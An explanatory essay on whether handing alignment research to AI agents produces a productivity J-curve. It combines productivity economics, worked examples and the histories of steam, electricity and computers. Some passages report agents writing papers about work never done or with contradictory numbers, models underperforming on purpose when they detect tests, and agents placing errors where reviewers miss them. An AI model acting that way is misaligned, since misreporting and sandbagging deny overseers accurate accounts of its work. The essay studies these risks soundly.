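# Would AI-automated alignment research show a delayed productivity payoff?

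## What a delayed payoff would mean for alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to show that they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results over many steps, now do a growing share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes handing more and more of the work to AI as a leading proposal for aligning systems far more capable than people.

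Earlier technologies suggest that the payoff could be slow. Firms that adopted electric motors or computers often waited years for their productivity to rise, because they first had to reorganise their work. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls and then rises above its old level. An alignment team that followed this pattern would produce less for a while after adopting AI agents, and more later. The timing matters because companies are also automating capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. If alignment research stalls for a year or two, it may not be able to make up the lost time.

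### What alignment researchers produce

Much alignment research is experimental. A researcher might look for a training method that stops a small model from telling users what they want to hear, a failure known as sycophancy, without making the model worse at mathematics. The project produces a finding, a method, and often an evaluation, which is a test that others can run on their own models.

Other work cannot be settled by experiment. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on whether AI can safely automate the field, calls this conceptual alignment research. It includes working out how a system might go wrong and devising oversight schemes that nobody can test yet. He considers safety cases at least partly conceptual. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use, and making one requires combining very different kinds of evidence into one estimate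 of risk. Bowkis and colleagues treat that estimate as the final product of the whole programme, and define it as the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden objective.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates out a more practical job, which he calls direct alignment work. For example, an engineer who audits one model's training data makes that model safer, whether or not anyone learns something general from the audit.

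### What AI agents do now

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Researchers first used agents for the middle steps. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staff first copied snippets of code from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now give agents hours of work at a time, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

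Some agents now run a research project from literature review to write-up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built what they call automated alignment researchers. Four agents survey the literature. Five others then work in parallel, each proposing a training method and writing it up as a short paper. Each then trains a small model for about half an hour and sends the model to a separate program for scoring. These five agents post their results to a shared forum and repeat the process for up to 48 hours. People chose the ten failures to work on and the benchmarks that define success.

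"Automation" covers a wide range of human involvement. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage where agents optimise against metrics while people set the targets and interpret the results. In their later stage, agents invent the metrics and increasingly write the safety assessments, and people act more like a funding body reading grant reports. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point where people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

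The field is much nearer the early stage. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance and the paper's figure of 77% for human agreement. Agents also struggle with the clutter of real projects. *ARE-bench* (Huang, 2026) tested them in researchers' actual workspaces, including outdated files and failed attempts. Three models passed about 69% of tasks on general requirements alone, but only 28% to 40% when they also had to respect earlier decisions and the state of the files.

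### Terms from economics

A general-purpose technology is one that many fields use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives electricity and the Internet as examples. Within a research team, the AI model fits this description because it can debug a training script and grade ten thousand transcripts, and the next release will probably do both better.

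Buying a technology seldom raises productivity until other things are in place, such as the grid and redesigned factories that electricity needed. Economists call these additions complementary investments, and they include tools, training, reorganisation and checking practices. Chen and colleagues had to make several. They wrote a monitor that reads each agent's code before the code may run, and they made every agent freeze its short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not adjust its story to fit them. This work does not fix any alignment failure by itself, but Carlsmith lists a shortage of such task-specific effort among the ways that automating alignment could fail.

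Such effort leaves behind intangible capital: lasting non-physical assets, such as know-how, that accounts seldom record. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier experiment of the same kind, the researchers learned that agents made more progress when each began from a different vague hint, and much less when they had to follow a prescribed workflow. A team that knows this will run its next project better, but learning it does not add to the team's count of finished studies.

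Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built their economic model on this gap in the accounts. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms are building intangible assets and too high once those assets yield returns. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly warns that the gains from AI may stay hidden until firms have redesigned their processes.

### Four patterns that look alike

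A hypothetical team of ten alignment researchers finishes ten sound studies a quarter, then adopts agents wherever it can. The table below uses invented figures to show four possible outcomes. The first number in each cell is how many studies the team counts that quarter. The second is its useful output, which is the number of sound studies plus the value of any lasting tools, expressed as an equivalent number of studies.

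| Pattern | Before agents | Six months in | One year in | Two years in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dip | 10 / 10 | 6 / 6 | 10 / 10 | 20 / 20 |
| Measured dip | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 | 10 / 12 | 20 / 20 |
| Lasting bottleneck | 10 / 10 | 14 / 14 | 14 / 14 | 14 / 14 |
| Empty gain | 10 / 10 | 20 / 8 | 30 / 8 | 30 / 8 |

In a real dip, the team gets less work done because its researchers spend weeks learning to brief agents, rerun experiments that an agent botched, and abandon half-finished tools. Both numbers fall, then recover as people learn. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data on a similar pattern in industry, where most early adopters of AI went through a period of disrupted production and then improved.

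In a measured dip, the count falls as far as in a real dip, but useful output doesn't drop, because the missing effort went into a harness, the software around an agent that gives it tools, experiments to run and scores to improve. Two years later, the count overstates the team's productivity, since part of the team's output comes from a harness that nobody lists among the inputs. To tell this apart from a real dip, researchers have to judge how long the harness will last. If the next generation of models makes it obsolete before its benefits make up for the effort of building it, the loss was real.

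A lasting bottleneck limits output without causing an initial dip. Suppose choosing questions and checking results took 70% of the time spent on each study, and agents now do the rest in a tenth of the time. Output rises to about 14 studies a quarter and stays there, and even instantaneous agents would barely raise it. A manager who had hoped for 50 might conclude that the payoff was still coming, but waiting will not help unless somebody speeds up the choosing and checking. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Its researchers say alignment research could face a similar bottleneck, with plenty of ideas for experiments but too little confidence in their results.

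The empty gain is the most worrying of the four. The number of studies doubles and then triples, reviewers approve the papers, and benchmark scores climb. But only eight of the studies are sound, which is fewer than before, because people who used to run careful experiments now spend their time approving plausible ones. Bowkis and colleagues explain how this could happen without sabotage by the agents. Human judgement is systematically flawed on some alignment tasks, and training agents to win human approval concentrates their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The team might find out only after a developer has relied on its work to release a model, and its useful output would then arguably have been negative.

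That last row of the table also shows a real dip in useful output, which has fallen by a fifth while the count has tripled. Anyone who looked for a J-curve in the team's own figures would see a rise instead of the initial dip.

### Why alignment output is hard to count

The table assumes that somebody can observe the second number. Alignment research is supposed to lower the chance that a deployed system does serious harm, but, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do such harm and watch what happens. Researchers measure proxies instead. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks can now quantify many common failures.

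Papers are the traditional measure of research output, and agents can now produce them with little effort. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-ups to real scientific papers, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions the scientists had set. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The follow-ups were not alignment research, but a simple count would have credited the agents with 135 papers.

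Benchmark scores are harder to fake but can still mislead. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, and a score of 1 meant matching a model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, the methods did carry over to models up to 4.7 times larger. A high score can therefore reflect a real improvement, but it needs to be checked outside the original benchmark.

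Combining benchmarks also creates problems. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) note that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and that models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test. Cotton-Barratt argues that if developers are better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment, improving scores on the best available metrics could leave them with worse systems than following their best guess would.

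Merged code is the easiest measure of productivity to collect, but probably the least informative. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 staff from across Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

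Outsiders can try to estimate how much AI speeds up AI development as a whole, as METR did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. There is no agreed way to measure the speedup in alignment research. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear even whether safety teams gain more or less from AI than other teams.

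### The question in testable form

To test for a delayed payoff, a team has to choose its measure of output before it starts using AI agents. One reasonable choice is the number of findings per researcher that an independent group can reproduce, or that hold up on models and tests the researchers never saw. This leaves out most conceptual work, which can't be checked in these ways, but it would show if output had grown without producing more reliable findings. To tell whether a dip in productivity is real or only an artifact of measurement, the team also needs to record the hours spent on tools and checking. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how researchers spend their time, and regular audits of how much AI-generated work is defective.

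With those records, a team could check whether its findings per researcher fall below the old level after it adopts agents, and for how many months they stay there. It could also check whether they then exceed the old level, and whether that gain holds up when someone rechecks the findings a year later.

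## The economic model of the productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain how measured productivity can dip. Their model adds one more kind of capital to the usual method of measuring it.

### Measuring productivity by subtraction

Economists work out productivity growth as a remainder. They start from the growth of output, subtract whatever extra labour and equipment can account for, and credit the rest to productivity. The method rests on a production function, which relates output to inputs:

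Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is measured output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. F gives the output those inputs would yield at a baseline level of efficiency. A is total factor productivity. If it rises by 10%, the same people with the same machines make 10% more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both K and L doubles output. They also assume perfect competition, so the wage w and the rental price of capital r each equal what one more unit of that input adds to output.

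Write g(Y) for the growth rate of Y, and likewise for the other quantities. Differentiating the production function and dividing by Y gives

g(A) = g(Y) − (rK/Y) × g(K) − (wL/Y) × g(L)

The fraction rK/Y is capital's share of income, and wL/Y is labour's. Suppose capital receives 30% of income and labour 70%, and that output grows by 3%, capital by 2% and labour by 1%. Growth in the inputs then accounts for 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 percentage points of output growth, and economists attribute the other 1.7 to productivity. They call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow.

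### Adding capital that nobody counts

Now let people spend part of their time building intangible capital. The equation becomes

Y + φI = A′ × F′(K, U, L)

I is the quantity of new intangible assets produced in the period, and φ is the price of one unit in terms of ordinary output, so φI is the value of the uncounted work. U is the existing stock of intangible capital. The primes distinguish true productivity and the fuller production function from the versions accountants use when they cannot see I or U.

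Intangible capital is an output in the quarter when somebody builds it and an input in every later quarter when somebody uses it. Accountants who overlook it therefore make two mistakes, which pull in opposite directions. Let η stand for the uncounted share of all output, φI/(Y + φI), and let v be the rental price of intangible capital, meaning what one more unit adds to output. The error in measured productivity growth, g(A) − g(A′), is then the sum of three parts:

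- −η × [(rK/Y) × g(K) + (wL/Y) × g(L)]. When a growing workforce puts some of its time into intangible assets, accountants see all the extra workers but only part of what they make. This makes measured growth too low.
- (1 − η) × (vU/Y) × g(U). A growing stock of intangible capital raises measured output. Accountants who can't see the stock credit the increase to productivity, which makes measured growth too high.
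- g(1 − η), the growth rate of the counted share of output. If people move from counted to uncounted work, this share shrinks and measured growth is too low. When they move back, it is too high.

A research team may adopt agents without changing its headcount or equipment. The part for growth in labour and capital is then zero, and the early error comes entirely from researchers moving to work that nobody counts.

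### Why the error changes sign

When a new technology arrives, almost none of the intangible capital that complements it exists. People have to build that capital before they can use it, so at first they produce a lot of uncounted output and use hardly any uncounted input, and measured productivity growth understates true growth. Later the stock of intangible capital is large, and its growth adds to measured output. This looks like a burst of productivity, so measured growth overstates true growth. Plotted over time, the error in measured growth dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. In the very long run, the uncounted benefits match the uncounted costs after allowing for a return on the investment, and the error in the level of productivity fades.

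This pattern comes from the economic argument that a stock has to exist before it can yield anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that their equations require the pattern. The J describes the error in measured productivity, not productivity itself. Measured productivity can rise every quarter and still be too low, so a team could go through an entire J-curve without its output ever falling.

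### When the model predicts no dip

If a technology needs no complementary investment, η stays at zero and there is nothing to mismeasure. The error also disappears if the accounts record the investment when people make it and the services when people use them.

Steady investment has nearly the same effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate from stock-market values that each dollar of US firms' research and development capital comes with about a dollar of intangible capital. Leaving out this intangible capital barely changes measured productivity, because firms have invested at a steady rate for decades and the two mistakes roughly cancel. The error was much larger for software, where investment was still growing quickly. By the same logic, if an alignment team had always spent a fifth of its time on tools and kept doing so after adopting agents, its measured productivity would be only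 slightly distorted.

A common accounting shortcut adds another condition. Statisticians seldom observe what capital earns, so they assign it whatever income labour does not receive. If intangible capital also grows at the same rate as physical capital, the model reduces to

g(A′) = (1 − η) × g(A) + η × [g(I) − g(K)]

Under this formula, measured productivity growth is too low only when intangible investment grows faster than physical capital by a margin larger than measured productivity growth itself. If measured productivity grows at 2% a year and capital at 3%, intangible investment would have to grow by more than 5% a year. It would easily grow that fast during a burst of harness-building, but not during routine maintenance.

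In later slides on the work, presented in 2022, Syverson cautions that mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the mismeasurement changed in the right direction and at the right time. Uncounted harness work cannot explain why a team's output fell this spring if the team was doing just as much of that work last year.

### Ten researchers and a harness

Ten researchers produce 10 units a quarter, where a unit might be one reproducible finding. They adopt agents, which make an hour of research 1.3 times as productive, but for two quarters they spend 40% of their time building a harness. The remaining 60% yields 10 × 0.6 × 1.3 = 7.8 units a quarter. Spending the other 40% on research would have produced another 5.2 units, so in this example each quarter's harness work counts as 5.2 units, which brings total output to 13 units a quarter.

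Once the harness is ready, upkeep takes 10% of their time and an hour of research produces twice as much as it did before agents. Output is 10 × 0.9 × 2 = 18 units a quarter.

| | Before agents | While building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted output | 10 | 7.8 | 18 |
| Harness work, valued at output forgone | 0 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Total output | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Measured productivity | 1 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
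| True productivity | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the bottom row, the harness counts as an output when the researchers build it and as an input when they use it. This calculation assumes that the AI model has not improved, so the harness accounts for the whole rise in the productivity of an hour's research, from 1.3 to 2. Measured productivity is 40% too low during construction and about 38% too high afterwards.

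In each of the two building quarters, the team produces 2.2 fewer units than before, for a total shortfall of 4.4. Afterwards it produces 8 more units a quarter than before, so it makes up the shortfall in 4.4/8 = 0.55 of a quarter, or about seven weeks. Less than eight months after adopting agents, the team's total output matches what it would have produced without them.

This calculation overstates the harness's benefit because it compares the team with one that has no AI. A team that used agents without ever building a harness would produce 13 units every quarter. Compared with that team, the team that builds the harness produces 10.4 fewer units in total over two quarters and then 5 more each quarter, so it needs slightly more than two quarters of use to make up the loss. A harness that doesn't last that long was not worth building, even though the team's output recovered quickly from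 the dip.

OpenAI describes a similar opening phase in a software project where agents wrote all the code. Early progress was slower than the engineers had expected because the agents lacked the tools and structure to pursue large goals. Providing these became the engineers' main job.

### What the example adds to the model

The two roles of intangible capital, and the early understatement and later overstatement, come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The example's numbers are invented, and it makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the harness does nothing until it is finished and then works at full strength, that every researcher is equally good at building tools and doing research, and that every finding is equally sound. It also ignores the cost of running agents, which can be large. In a test by Anthropic, a harness with several agents produced a much better app than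 a single agent did, but cost more than 20 times as much.

The example differs most from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' model in how it values the harness. They use share prices. If investors pay more for a firm than its recorded assets are worth, the excess is an estimate of its intangible capital, including its spending on adjusting to new equipment. Investors presumably pay little for tools that don't work. A research team has no share price, and valuing its harness at the output forgone would count 5.2 units a quarter as investment even if nobody ever used the harness. In that case, the team would really have produced only 7.8 units, and the time spent on the harness would have been wasted.

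Learning also makes it harder to tell a real dip from a measured one. *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?* (Hornstein and Krusell, 1996) models a new plant that starts at 80% of its potential, with workers closing 30% of the remaining gap each year. When equipment begins to improve faster, more people work in new plants where they have little experience. Measured productivity growth slows for a while, but output growth slows only if experience with old equipment transfers poorly to the new. The paper represents poor transfer by lowering the starting level to 60%, and in that version the slowdown lasts no more than five years.

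Researchers adopting agents may be closer to the case where existing skills transfer poorly. Someone who writes excellent training code may not have learned to brief an agent or to spot a plausible experiment that tests the wrong thing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would count these new skills as intangible capital. That is reasonable if the researcher will use them for years, but the team still produces fewer findings while the researcher is learning them.

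### Slower building and smaller gains

Output falls during construction if the share of time left for research, multiplied by the boost from agents, is below 1. With a boost of 1.3, the team avoids a dip by spending less than 23% of its time on the harness. If it spends 40%, agents would have to make the remaining research about 1.67 times as productive to keep output at 10.

The table below varies the example. The last two columns count quarters from the day the harness is finished. The first of these compares the team with its old output of 10, and the second with the 13 units it could produce using agents alone.

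| Case | Output while building | Output afterwards | Quarters to recover the shortfall against 10 | Quarters to catch up with agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7.8 for two quarters | 18 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| Building takes twice as long | 7.8 for four quarters | 18 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Productivity ends at 1.5, not 2 | 7.8 for two quarters | 13.5 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
| Slower building and smaller gain | 7.8 for four quarters | 13.5 | 2.5 | 41.6 |
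| Same effort spread over four quarters | 10.4 for four quarters | 18 | No shortfall | 2.1 |

Doubling the harness's build time doubles the wait but does little lasting damage, while a smaller final productivity gain is much worse. If productivity ends at 1.5, the team recovers its shortfall in about four months, and its manager might reasonably declare the project a success. But the team would need more than five years to catch up with one that had skipped the harness. If productivity ends below about 1.44, it would never catch up, because upkeep would outweigh what the harness added. A lasting bottleneck could easily keep productivity that low.

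Spreading the same work over four quarters at 20% of the team's time removes the dip, but after a year the team has produced only 41.6 units, compared with 51.6 for the team that built quickly. A team that shows no dip may therefore be delaying its gains, and a manager who forbids any fall in quarterly output would be choosing the slower route.

### Harnesses that expire

Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that capital depreciates at a steady rate. But a harness can lose much of its value on the day a new model comes out, because many of its parts were built to make up for weaknesses in the old model.

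An engineer at Anthropic describes how this happened over three Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled up, so the harness periodically cleared the context and passed notes to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, and the engineer dropped the resets, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says had become "dead weight". The next harness split each project into short sprints. Opus 4.6 was released while the engineer was still simplifying that design, and it made the sprints unnecessary too.

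Some parts of the harness were still useful. Without a separate agent to plan the work, Opus 4.6 built apps with fewer features. An agent that tested the finished app still caught serious gaps in ambitious projects, but it was a needless expense on tasks the new model could already do well alone. Working out which parts were no longer needed also took effort. The engineer first cut the harness back drastically, but it performed worse and it was hard to tell why. The engineer then removed one part at a time and checked the effect.

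Written instructions can also become outdated. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company deleted more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding product for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old instructions had conflicted with each other or with what the user wanted. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, likewise says that mechanisms his team had relied on turned into "shackles" once the model improved. Others report that a provider's update can change how their system performs even when they have changed nothing. A team may therefore have to rebuild when it had not planned to.

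In the ten-researcher example, suppose a new model arrives every four quarters and makes the harness worthless. The team spends two quarters building a new harness and two using it, so its output in each four-quarter cycle is 7.8, 7.8, 18 and 18 units. Although output more than doubles halfway through each cycle, it averages 12.9 units a quarter, slightly less than the 13 the team could have produced with agents alone. If half of the harness remained useful after each new model, rebuilding would take only one quarter and the average would rise to about 15.5.

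Better models would raise output during the later dips. If the second model made research 1.7 times as productive without any harness, output during the next rebuild would fall steeply from 18 to 10.2, but it would still be above what the team produced before it had agents. The team's output would therefore fall below its pre-AI level only once, even though it would dip every year relative to the previous quarter.

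Economists have modelled repeated cycles like these for earlier technologies. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, theorize that each new generation of a general-purpose technology prompts a new round of complementary investment. In their model, output and productivity grow slowly or even decline until enough compatible inputs exist, and then growth picks up. Jovanovic (2006), in *Asymmetric Cycles*, estimates that firms move to new technologies long before perfecting the old ones, with productivity in current practice 20% below its maximum.

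How often alignment teams go through this cycle will depend on what they build. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) concludes that no single fixed harness is best for every model, so a team that tunes its harness to one model will probably have to redo that work when it changes models. Teams can make other investments last. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic describes separating the harness from the record of an agent's work and from the environment where the agent runs code, so that engineers can replace one without disturbing the others. For an alignment team, the lasting parts would probably include records of past experiments, data that agents have never seen, and rules such as fixing a hypothesis before looking at the results. A safety test might not last as long, because a stronger model may recognise it as a test.

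Agents could also do more of the rebuilding. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model attempts a set of tasks, a program groups its failures by type, and the same model proposes small changes to its own harness. The system keeps the changes that pass evaluation and repeats the process. This comes close to a special case that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention in a footnote, where intangible capital alone produces more intangible capital. In that case, nobody has to leave counted work to build it, so measured productivity is correct and there is no dip. If agents reduced the time the ten researchers spend on building from 40% to 15%, the team would produce 11 units a quarter during construction instead of 7.8. But *Self-Harness* relies on a fixed evaluator to decide which changes to keep, and in alignment research someone would first have to build a trustworthy one.

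## What steam, electricity and computers show

Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took decades to visibly raise national productivity, but none of them clearly lowered it first. The delays had different causes. Early steam engines cost too much to run, electric motors required new factories, and computers required offices to reorganize their work. Only some of these causes apply to a team of alignment researchers.

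### Steam engines

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British labour productivity, meaning output per worker. He counted the gains from workers having more steam power to use and from that power becoming cheaper to supply. Together, these added at most 0.02 percentage points a year before 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850, 0.38 from 1850 to 1870, and 0.21 from 1870 to 1910. Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years.

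For most of that time, steam was a poor bargain. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and by 1830 steam engines had only just caught up with water wheels as a source of power. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, and Cornish tin mines used them early in the century, but they were not economical for textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. By 1870 the annual cost had fallen to £8.

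Railways were the largest complementary investment. Britain's first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital equalled 30% of annual national output. Railways accounted for about two-thirds of steam's contribution to growth between 1850 and 1870.

Crafts's figures show no dip. British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7% a year over the next half-century and 2.4% a year from 1831 to 1873. Averages over such long periods could hide a few bad years, but steam was too small a part of the economy before 1830 to have caused a national dip. Reorganising sooner would not have helped much, because a mill owner who rebuilt around a Watt engine in 1800 would still have had to wait decades for cheaper steam.

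### Electric factories

Electrification fits the productivity J-curve better. The economic historian Paul David made it the standard comparison for computers in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts his point that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery at the turn of the twentieth century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

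*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines therefore stood in rows under the shafts, even when the work called for a different order. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

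Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and left everything else alone. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Other factories gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which was called group drive. The final step was unit drive, with a motor on every machine and no shafts. Engineers could then place machines in the order of production and run cranes through the space where the shafts had been. They could also build lighter factories, because the roof no longer had to carry heavy machinery.

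Factories gained far more from the new layouts than from saving energy, since driving the machines probably made up only about a twentieth of production costs. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, reported that factories with electric drive often got 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Those were manufacturers' own estimates, but they suggest that an individual factory did not have to wait 40 years for its payoff.

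Most factories waited to switch to electricity because their old plants, designed for steam or water power, still worked. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that scrapping such plants was rarely profitable. That changed when regional utilities made electricity much cheaper during the First World War and firms began building new plants in the 1920s. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

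The table below compares the spread of motors with two measures of productivity in US manufacturing, which Devine takes from work by John Kendrick. Both measures start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | None | 100 | 100 |
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
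| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose from each date to the next. Output per unit of capital halved by 1919 and then partly recovered, a pattern much like a J-curve. But electrification cannot be the main cause of the fall, because more than half of it came before 1899, when factories had few electric motors.

Changes in the labor market, along with electricity, contributed to the productivity gains of the 1920s. David and Wright note that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and tried harder to keep their workers. The new factories needed people who could read, calculate and learn one routine after another, and American high schools had recently begun to produce many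 more of them.

Britain electrified later but faster, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to British firms being able to adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. Yet productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% to 1.9% a year. One likely reason is that Britain's apprenticeships were declining and no new form of training had replaced them, so firms could copy the motors much more easily than the workers' skills.

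### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, blames part of the delay on the kind of computer firms bought. In the 1970s, manufacturers sold machines designed for particular jobs, such as preparing contracts and insurance forms. General-purpose personal computers replaced them in the 1980s. An office worker could now produce a polished report with charts, but the office worked much as before. Many firms used their new computers as terminals for the old mainframe.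 Firms had not made the complementary investments needed to redesign the work people did together and to support it with software and training.

Productivity growth eventually picked up. Crafts reproduces estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that US labour productivity grew by 1.54% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001. Computers, software and telecommunications equipment account for the entire acceleration.

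David's argument would predict a somewhat different payoff, however. Of the extra 0.92 percentage points a year that these technologies contributed, 0.56 came from firms buying more equipment and 0.36 from manufacturers becoming better at making it. Gains from redesigned offices should appear mainly as productivity growth in the rest of the economy, but that growth slowed from 0.61 to 0.47 points a year.

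One possible reason is that firms were still investing in their redesigns. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for uncounted intangible capital, US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software had a larger effect than hardware. The gap grew by an average of about 0.3% a year after 2004 and was still growing in 2017, so official growth was still too low. Decades after firms began buying software, the estimates still did not show the later part of the J-curve. They depend on share prices, and would be too large if investors had overvalued the firms that bought software.

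The revival in productivity growth in the late 1990s did not last. According to Syverson's 2022 slides on the work of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, labour productivity grew more slowly after 2004 than before in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

### Economists who see no J-curve

The simplest rival explanation is that computers made up too small a share of national output and of the capital stock to have much effect, an argument Triplett (1999) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. David cites estimates that computers provided 0.56% of the services of US business equipment in 1979 and 18.4% in 1992. He also cites Sichel's calculation that hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth between 1987 and 1993. On this view, firms mainly needed more computers, and the reorganisation was secondary.

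The dates are another problem for the J-curve. In figures that David helped to compile, growth in total factor productivity fell from about 1.4% a year before 1966 to 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Computers were still scarce when that slump began, so adopting them can't have started it, and at most they were slow to end it.

Crafts doubts that there was much of a paradox. Computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. He writes that their effect came quickly by historical standards, and that the puzzle may be why people expected so much.

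Other economists point to errors in the statistics that have little to do with intangible capital. Price indexes that miss improvements in quality overstate inflation, which leads to real output being understated. An official US commission concluded in 1997 that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. Zvi Griliches suggested that such errors had grown over time, as services and other industries with hard-to-measure output became a larger part of the economy. David calculates that this shift explains less than 12% of the slowdown Griliches was studying.

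David thinks mismeasurement, exaggerated hopes and a slow transition all played a part. He also warns that the transition can fail, because firms may spend heavily on arrangements they later abandon.

The argument from small numbers, that a technology is too scarce to produce a measurable gain, is least relevant to alignment research. Agents already write most of the code at Anthropic. If a team there still saw no gain, exaggerated hopes and wasted effort would be much more plausible explanations than a shortage of AI.

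### Factories that adopted AI

National statistics mix firms at every stage of adoption, so data on individual plants give a closer view. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a dip in productivity in plant-level data. They worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of manufacturers. This was before ChatGPT, and the AI was mostly machine vision, forecasting and similar systems. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 28,500 plants, 22.8% reported using any AI in 2021.

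The 2025 paper scores each plant on how widely it uses AI, then compares plants that are similar in size, industry, equipment, management and other digital technology. Plants one standard deviation higher on the AI scale had total factor productivity 1.33% lower. A separate comparison measured each of about 55,000 firms against itself from 2012 to 2017. Productivity fell by around 2% for a one standard deviation increase in a firm's AI use.

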